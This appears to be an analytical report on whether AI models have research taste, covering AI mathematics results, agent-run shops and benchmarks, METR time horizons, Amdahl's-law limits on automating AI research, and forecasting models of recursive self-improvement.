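To tell the two abilities apart, researchers need cases where a model and the experts disagree and someone finds out which was right. Kanke's design comes closest because it included running the experiments that the models ranked last as well as those they ranked highest. But each experiment had to finish within 45 minutes on a single computer chip. Testing whether a model was right to prefer an unpopular three-year project would require carrying out the whole project.

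## What do models achieve when the goal is set, and when it is left open?

In the studies of research taste, a model usually made one choice and stopped. AI systems also did a lot of real work in 2026, and their success depended heavily on how much of the goal someone had already set. At one extreme, a person states a problem exactly and a computer can check the answer. At the other, the system has to decide what deserves attention, and people may disagree about whether it decided well. The most impressive results at the first extreme are in mathematics.

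### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a more common distance becomes the unit. In a large grid, a point has four neighbours at distance 1, twelve at distance 5 (such as the point three steps across and four up), and thirty-six at distance 65. Choosing the distance well gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

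OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

People chose the problem. Erdős had offered $500 for an answer, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had put it on a list of the top ten a month earlier. OpenAI gave the model a collection of these problems as a test.

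The model chose the approach. Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have had to do to find the proof: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend his grid to other number systems, and know enough advanced number theory to finish. OpenAI ensured the first by setting the problem, and the model did the other three. It spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample, according to the number theorist Arul Shankar. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false.

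Sawin gives another reason people missed the proof. Erdős's method stays within one number system and uses more and more primes. Using a different single number system gives no better result, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to continue. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through larger and larger number systems.

Deciding which approach deserves effort is a small judgement of worth. But the model may have relied more on persistence than on judging which approaches were promising. Bloom observes that AI often gets its most surprising results by persisting with approaches that people would dismiss as a waste of time.

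Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a hint of about one bit, since the alternative is "look for a proof". If the hints take k bits, an expert who doesn't have them can try all 2^k possibilities. A machine can work through the 1,024 possibilities that ten bits allow, but thirty bits allow more than a billion, and then even a machine needs some sense of where to look. Gowers guessed that this proof needed fewer hints than Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem. He also expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away like this.

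### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a known formula. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

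In this case a person chose the problem and much of the approach. Alpöge writes that the hypothesis had been sacred to him since childhood, and that as a student he tried to learn every tool that might help. In October 2026 he recognized one of OpenAI's new results as a version of Stepanov's method with an ingredient missing.

Stepanov's method proves the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting. It uses an expression that is zero at many points, where each zero counts several times, as x³ has a triple zero at 0. Finding this count, called the multiplicity, normally involves differentiation, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

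Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to a full-scale setting that resembled it. Following the toy version, they tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. He says that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and that he does not yet understand the parts of the argument in which it was the expert.

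Outsiders cannot check this division of labour because, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out, Alpöge has not published his prompts or computing budget. He also works for the company that makes Claude. But if his account is roughly right, Claude showed very good judgement about which steps to try once a person had picked the setting.

Claude was much worse at judging what a reader needs. When Alpöge had it write up the proof in ordinary language, it produced more than 250,000 pages. Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge called the document "slop" and released only the Lean code.

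AI systems explained the proof better when people decided what the explanation should look like. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used three of them to write a 265-page working guide within two days of the announcement, though the guide assumes thirteen statements without proving them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports checking a shortened proof from 25 November, which is 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length.

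Many mathematicians had expected that a proof would require new theory, meaning concepts that explain why a whole family of statements is true. Five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be resolved around 2050. Nobody yet knows whether Claude's proof contains such theory. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that at first glance the proof has "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell whether the proof is a conceptual breakthrough or a clever use of existing techniques.

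Tao has since complained that mathematicians learned almost nothing from the work, and compared it to "strip-mining the landscape", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. That may be a fair description of the first few days, but people had barely begun to read the proof by then, so his complaint is weak evidence about what it contains.

The complaint does identify a kind of judgement that Lean cannot check. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not whether anyone will use its ideas again. A good concept makes other problems easier to think about, and mathematicians may need years to find out whether it does.

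### When attempts are cheap

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a collection of open mathematical problems to an unreleased version of its model Astra, which solved ten of them. The ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of a model OpenAI already sold. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. In October it released 706 results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

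Models already on sale could then prove at least one of the ten August results, the existence of non-sofic groups. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, infers that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. This is partly true, but news that a problem has been solved also helps, because people learn from it that the problem is worth another try, and often whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

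Low prices mean there is less need to judge in advance which problems AI can solve. The mathematician Daniel Litt notes that a person picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best independent work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If a failed attempt also costs $200, a company can try 1,000 problems for $200,000.

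The company still needs a list of 1,000 problems that somebody wants solved. Mathematicians have kept such lists for generations, but a firm that washes hospital linen has no such list. OpenAI wrote in May that people choose the problems that matter. Gowers does not expect this to last in mathematics, and guesses that AI will soon be very good at asking interesting questions.

### Record-breaking curves

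In a search for unusual elliptic curves, AI had a precise target but nobody had a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its *rank* is roughly the number of separate starting solutions needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Mathematicians found one with rank at least 28 in 2006 and another with rank at least 29 in 2024.

In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31. In one prompt, reproduced in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, they defined rank, asked for a curve of rank at least 30 along with 30 independent solutions to prove it, and specified the format of the answer file. A program can check such an answer regardless of how it was found.

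Other searchers joined in and examined about 10 billion billion curves. By 19 November they had found three with rank at least 32, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. All the new curves came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several other suitable surfaces since August. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering that question will require a new idea.

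Quanta presents the episode as a sign of AI's current limits, but it is limited evidence for that, because people don't have the new idea either and the Riemann proof appeared a day later. The prompt also asked for a curve, not a theory of ranks. The search shows that a system can break a record many times over without bringing anyone closer to answering the question that made the record interesting.

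### Running a shop

Commercial work leaves more for the system to decide. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes at employees' request and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give discounts, and the shop lost money.

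None of these mistakes involved a hard calculation. Claude could have worked out that $100 is more than $15, but it did not treat the offer as worth acting on. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking customers and costs, and the loss-making weeks mostly stopped.

Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them and cope with late deliveries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated, by calculation rather than from human play, that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, far more than either model made. In an earlier version of the simulation, one person with no preparation played for five hours and finished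 with $844, well below the best model's average of about $2,200.

Running a vending machine still has a clear goal, because the score is the bank balance. The AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, left more for the agents to decide. In April 2025, AI Digest gave each of four AI agents a computer and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month. Some donors were probably people who enjoyed watching the experiment, so the total is a poor measure of the agents' judgement.

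Developers have since replaced all these models several times, so the models' mistakes are better evidence of how open-ended work goes wrong than of how much the best systems of late 2026 would earn.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR has more recent results for both kinds of work. To measure a time horizon, it has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long each takes. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates how long a task the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks,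 they usually matched or beat the people METR tested.

A horizon of 27 hours means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean the model can replace that person for three working days, because the person's job includes tasks that METR cannot score this way. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, in a little under two years (about six doublings), but only on tasks like the ones METR used.

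METR therefore added tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on the tasks that are hard to score, but started from a lower level.

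The first result is striking because designing a useful evaluation is close to what an AI research company would need from an automated researcher. But METR's staff know what METR has tried and what it needs next, and an outside expert without that knowledge might also propose evaluations they would not use. To separate poor judgement from missing background, METR could have its staff score designs from the models and from outside researchers without knowing who produced each one.

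In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between test scores and ordinary work is already large, even within software. The evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones.

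This is a useful correction for anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast about whole jobs, but it doesn't show that poor judgement causes the shortfall. Messy work also involves unwritten requirements, old code and colleagues who are slow to reply. Staff who trust a model more may also give it harder work, which lowers its success rate even while the model is improving.

### Why open-ended work goes worse

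Weak memory probably accounts for part of the problem in projects that go on for months, since better record-keeping did seem to help the shop in Anthropic's office. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because models don't do consistently well on short open-ended tasks either, such as scoring a philosophical argument or choosing the better of two research proposals. Nearly all the models that Baig and colleagues tested were close to chance at choosing the better proposal. In the first Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs found no clear connection between a model's breakdowns and the point at which it ran out of room for earlier text.

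Perhaps developers have simply made less effort. Language models were strangely bad at mathematics until companies made it a priority, and then they improved enormously. In September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on a group of mathematical problems and solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow, within about a week.

But money buys less when a program can't check the results. Suppose one in a thousand attempts at a proof succeeds. After 3,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one has worked, and a program can find it. If one in a thousand evaluation designs is useful, a company can generate 3,000 of those too, but somebody has to pick out the good ones. An expert who needs 15 minutes for each would take 750 hours. The company could have an AI system do the sorting, but its ability to tell good designs from bad ones is what is in question.

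So the lack of effort may itself result from scarce feedback. Developers put effort into tasks where they can tell whether it is working, and reinforcement learning needs many reliable rewards. If scarce feedback is the main cause, models should get better at judging quality when they are trained on a record of past verdicts. They did when Tong and colleagues trained them on citations and Gong and colleagues trained them on journal ranks, so training can improve at least their ability to predict a field's verdicts.

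Critics often offer models' lack of judgement about what is worthwhile as a rival explanation for the gap. On its own, this mostly describes the gap. It explains the gap if judgement is a separate ability that feedback cannot produce, as some of the philosophical arguments imply. The unit distance proof is evidence against that view, because the model chose a direction that most experts had ruled out and followed it to the end. A critic can reply that the model showed patience rather than good judgement. OpenAI's tests of how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing are relevant here, since a system with good judgement should take fewer wrong turns than one that tries everything.

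Scarce feedback best explains the evidence. The same family of models can prove the Riemann hypothesis and write a useless 250,000-page account of the proof because Lean can check every line of a proof but not whether a page is worth reading. If so, models should also improve faster at open-ended work that produces quick results, such as advertising.

### Whether skill at checkable work spreads

According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, the central question about METR's results is whether training on mathematics and code also improves a model's judgement elsewhere. If it does, the shortage of feedback matters much less.

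*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by arguing that its methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for such work does not extend far beyond abstract fields, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because Yudkowsky's claim covers only what people can test, and nobody has a reliable test for a good wedding.

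The evidence is mixed. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was not built specifically for mathematics, so general training can produce specialized skill, though that training usually includes plenty of mathematics. Anthropic's models also improved quickly at choosing the next step in an investigation. But some of the models that did badly in the test by Baig and colleagues were among the strongest at other tasks.

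Comparing successive commercial models cannot show why they get better at open-ended work, because companies change many parts of the training at once. A model may improve because it learned something general from mathematics, or because the company also paid thousands of experts to rate its business plans.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with an open model. They would train one copy only on problems that a program can check and leave another copy as it was. Both copies would then choose between projects whose results are known but are not in the training data, such as results kept in a company's internal records. Suppose the trained copy's score on checkable problems rises from 40% to 80%. If its success at picking the better of two projects rises from 55% to 70%, the training has also made it much better at choosing projects. If that rises only to 56%, developers will have to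 find separate feedback for open-ended work in each field.

METR can also repeat its own tasks with each new generation of models. Higher scores on philosophical arguments would be modest evidence that the gap is closing, since developers could train for that task once they knew about it. The evidence would be stronger if METR's staff began to adopt evaluations designed by models about as often as those designed by experienced colleagues, without knowing who had designed each one. It would be stronger still if the adopted evaluations then revealed problems in AI systems that nobody had thought to look for.

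## If models never learn to choose problems, how fast could AI research still go?

If training on problems that a program can check never teaches models to choose good projects, people would have to keep deciding the direction of research, including AI research. Many short timelines depend on AI speeding up AI research, because better systems would help build still better ones. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI companies' growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

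### Why the slowest part sets the limit

In a hypothetical 100-day AI research project, a researcher spends 20 days deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 80 days writing code and running experiments. If AI systems take over the coding and experiments and do them ten times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 8. The whole project then takes 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times as fast, because the researcher's 20 days haven't changed.

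The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

where h is the share of the original time that still needs people, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes.

| Share left to people (h) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

If people still do 20% of the work, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good the systems become at the rest. Cutting that share to 5%, with machines doing their part ten times as fast (k = 10), speeds research up more than keeping it at 20% and making the machines' part instantaneous. But even a 3.6-fold speed-up would fit ten years of research into less than three, so although the need for human judgement may limit the acceleration, it could still be large.

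People's share, h, is easy to misjudge because it is based on how long the work took before automation. In the 28-day project, deciding takes the researcher 20 days, or 71% of the time, although h is only 20%. If a company's researchers now do little except choose directions, that may only mean the company has automated most of their other work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Such records from before and after automation would help to estimate h.

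The formula also assumes that the machines wait while the researcher thinks. If she chooses the next project while they work on the current one, she can start a new project every 20 days. Each project still takes 28 days, but the company finishes them five times as often as before.

### Many poor choices instead of a few good ones

More seriously, the formula treats people's choices as a fixed amount of work that nothing can replace. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's experiments succeeds, but only one in fifty of a model's. If the model runs ten times as many experiments, it gets the same number of successes without her. People's share of the work then falls almost to zero, even though the model's judgement is still poor.

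This is more realistic in machine learning than in many other fields, because experiments there often end in a score that a program can read. It works less well when the hard decision is what to measure. Running ten times as many experiments also takes about ten times the computing power, unless the extra ones are smaller.

The formula also doesn't account for problems getting harder. Suppose each doubling of a system's efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. A company that suddenly works five times as fast will be back to its old rate of progress after a little over two doublings. To stay above that rate, it has to keep working faster, which it can't do indefinitely if people's share of the work stays the same.

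### Anthropic's argument that taste may not be needed

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that AI research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never developed good research taste. The argument starts from how Anthropic's employees progress. New engineers get a task that somebody else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced engineers get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter, which is the decision the analyst at the linen company faced.

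According to Anthropic, people still have to supply the goal, but they often no longer have to supply the method. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, although another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a problem anyone could see was important. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, and finished in about two hours what would normally take two or three days.

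Anthropic accepts that models still have large gaps in their ability to choose goals, and that today's training methods may not close them. But it argues that AI research rarely depends on great ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind all the leading language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that.

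The history is roughly right, but even incremental research requires someone to choose what to scale up and which failures to investigate. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, but gives no measurement. If the share is 9% and everything else goes ten times as fast, research goes 5.5 times as fast, and it can never exceed about 11 times, however much the rest speeds up. If the share is 1%, research goes 9.2 times as fast, and the limit is 100 times. The argument therefore depends heavily on this share, for which nobody has published good evidence.

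Anthropic also describes the acceleration as compounding, meaning that each gain makes further gains easier. This can be true for a while, but if people's share stays at 5%, raising k from 10 to 100 raises the speed-up only from 6.9 to 16.8, and no value of k can raise it past 20. Compounding can continue past that limit only if models take over some of the choosing, or if a poor choice wastes too little to matter.

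### What the agents did with a problem people chose

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment it published in April 2026. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The score had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method closes:

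share closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The agents closed 97% of the gap, which would mean a score of 79.4 if the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week, or about 80 hours between them if they worked ordinary hours. The agents spent 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, so part of their advantage was that they tried for longer. Those extra hours are also the point of using agents, since a company can start another hundred agents much more easily than it can hire a hundred researchers.

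The agents designed every experiment, so they made many small decisions about what was worth trying. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Perhaps the agents found something that worked only in the small setting because the score didn't reward finding anything more general. A good researcher might have noticed this and tested the method on larger models early on. Or the method may have transferred poorly for reasons nobody could have foreseen, since many human results on small models don't transfer either. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Anthropic could investigate by asking agents and people to predict which of their own results will hold up in larger models, before anyone tests them.

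### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures, and in one of them the trend stalls. More data and computing power may not produce the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Alternatively, the world may run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, including the quality of Claude's code. However, research judgement is hard to measure, so improvement in measurable abilities is only weak evidence that judgement will improve too.

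In another, AI systems do most of the development while people keep setting directions and judging results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this one, and expects that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person can produce 100 times as much only if people do no more than 1% of the original work, and 1,000 times as much only if they do no more than 0.1%. People would struggle to do all the choosing within that share unless each choice directed far more work than it does now. Human review is already a limit at Anthropic, where engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

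In the remaining scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Models would have to choose problems well enough to do this. Anthropic expects that people would then mostly check and oversee the work, and that the pace would depend on computing power and how efficiently the systems used it.

### Research taste in a forecasting model

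The AI Futures Project gives research taste an explicit place in the forecasting model it released in December 2025. It treats taste as the value a company gets from each experiment, so that

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Doubling the company's taste helps as much as doubling its throughput, the rate at which it runs experiments. The company's taste is an average across its researchers. AI judgement raises this average slowly at first, when it replaces only the weakest researchers' judgement, and faster once every researcher relies on it.

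Research effort improves *software efficiency*, S, which is how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power. The model uses this equation:

rate of increase of S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Here β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S takes twice as much effort as the one before. *Effective compute* is S multiplied by the computing power used for training. The taste parameter, m, is the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles.

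If throughput and training compute stay fixed and AI supplies the taste, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| m | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months |

These values are only illustrations, but the pace of progress depends heavily on m. If m is greater than β, improvements in taste alone accelerate progress until it approaches physical limits. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity". If m is 0, taste never improves, and progress slows unless the company gets more computing power or runs more experiments.

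With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 38% chance that m is large enough for a taste-only singularity, in which better taste is enough to produce runaway progress. In many of the simulated futures without one, AI still quickly reaches a level far beyond human ability.

The 38% is only as accurate as the estimates of m and β. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, explains that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The forecasters put an interactive version online so that people who disagree can change the values. Estimating m well would require knowing how much more an AI model with twice the effective compute gets out of each experiment. Tests of whether AI models agree with experts, or can predict citations, don't measure taste in those units.

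### What AI companies have measured so far

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. According to a Russian-language article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong.

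A change counts towards the 88% whether a person spent two days on it or two minutes. The figure shows that people are still involved nearly everywhere, but it is little evidence of how much they slow things down. It would therefore be a mistake to put 88% into the formula as people's share of the work, which would limit the speed-up to 1.14 (1/0.88).

DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only a few months of data, DeepMind could neither confirm nor rule out a modest acceleration. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

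Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with faster development and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no figure for the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes. Models may have become more useful in those weeks, but a general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the October measurements.

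Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi summarizes a METR investigation at the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly, roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

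Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Zvi, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether human judgement limits the pace of AI research.

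The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's index rose about 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The measures also differ, and one company may use AI better than the other. METR's estimate covers models that Anthropic had not released, and Zvi notes that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue that the pace has hardly changed.

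Even a confirmed doubling would not show how much judgement matters. If AI caused all of it, the formula fits a company where people's share is 44% and the rest goes ten times as fast, but it also fits one where people's share is 5% and the rest goes 2.1 times as fast. In the first company, people's choices already limit the pace severely, and research can never go much more than twice as fast as before. In the second, better coding agents could still speed research up by a further factor of almost ten.

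Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the company's agents are still far from being able to do all the work that doesn't depend on taste. In October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cannot be sure how much of the improvement comes from better agents, because its researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

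OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that models are beginning to contribute to ideas in pretraining while people still choose the directions.

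### Computing power as the tighter limit

A shortage of computing power may slow a company's research much more than a shortage of good judgement. Suppose that in the 100-day project, the researcher needs only 5 days for decisions but spends 30 waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. If the other 65 days of work go ten times as fast, the project takes 41.5 days, a speed-up of 2.4. Removing the 5 days of decisions as well would raise the speed-up only to 2.7. The company would gain much more from extra chips than from a model with perfect judgement, unless that judgement also reduced the number of training runs.

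Computing power has driven much of the progress so far. Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, according to the website i-SCOOP's summary of a Google DeepMind paper. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1.5, rising investment about 2.5, and better algorithms 3 or more. Automated research mainly affects the algorithms. If they improved twice as fast, their yearly factor would rise from 3 to 9, and total growth from about 11-fold to 34-fold a year. Each tenfold increase would then take about eight months instead of eleven and a half, which is only about 1.5 times as fast.

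But AI systems can also find ways to use less computing power. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting a similar gain in real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Still, more efficient code can shorten the 30 days of waiting, and researchers can shorten them further by experimenting on small models, at the risk that the results will not carry over to large ones.

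OpenAI's survey roughly shows how researchers weigh these limits. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Computing power can't be the only thing holding them back, since they would trade some of it for agents. But they seem to regard it as scarcer than staff, because they would give up a smaller share of it for the same agents.

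Poor judgement also slows research more when computing power is scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month. If one in five succeeds when people choose them and one in fifty when models do, the company gets 200 successes with people choosing and 20 with models. The models can't make up the difference by running ten times as many experiments, because the chips are already in use. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep people choosing experiments even after AI systems can do everything else, whereas a company with spare chips might do better to let the models choose.

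## How do forecasts of general AI depend on this question?

A forecaster who doubts that models will soon learn to choose good problems should lower the chance of early AGI, but how much depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance that current methods supply the needed judgement by a certain year. Let a be the chance of AGI by that year if they do, and b the chance if they don't. Then

chance of AGI = p × a + (1 − p) × b

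Suppose the year is 2035, a is 60% and b is 15%. Someone who puts p at 80% gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%. Someone who puts p at 40% gets 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%. They disagree strongly about what training can teach, but their forecasts differ by 18 percentage points.

That difference is the disagreement about p multiplied by the gap between a and b, or 0.4 × 45 points. If a were 60% and b were 55%, the same disagreement would move the forecast by only 2 points. A sceptic therefore has to defend a low b as well as a low p. The value of b is above zero partly because somebody may find a new method, and partly because AGI may not need the ability, for instance if thousands of attempts that each take little compute make up for poor choices.

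Treating an ability as strictly necessary sets b to zero. An older forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, held that such AI "depends critically" on a new kind of reinforcement learning that does not have to gather its experience in sequence, and gave this kind of learning a 40% chance of being developed. A commenter asked why it was necessary, since people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and a system that learned only as fast as a person would still have time before 2043. This objection raises b but does not change p. With p at 40% and a at 60%, raising b from 0 to 15% lifts the forecast from 24% to 33%.

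The numbers a and b are conditional forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains that such forecasts differ from claims about causes. If models learn good judgement by 2035, it may be because chips were plentiful and research went well, and both would make AGI more likely anyway. So teaching models judgement would probably not raise the chance of AGI by the full 45 points.

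### Why "missing now" says little

Forecasters who agree that current models lack judgement can still disagree about p, a and b. Suppose two forecasters agree about today's models, including that the ability is missing at the end of 2026. One thinks developers have a 20% chance of supplying it in each year that they haven't yet done so, and the other thinks 5%. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, p comes to 87% for the first (1 − 0.8⁹) and 37% for the second (1 − 0.95⁹). With a and b as before, their forecasts are 54% and 32%.

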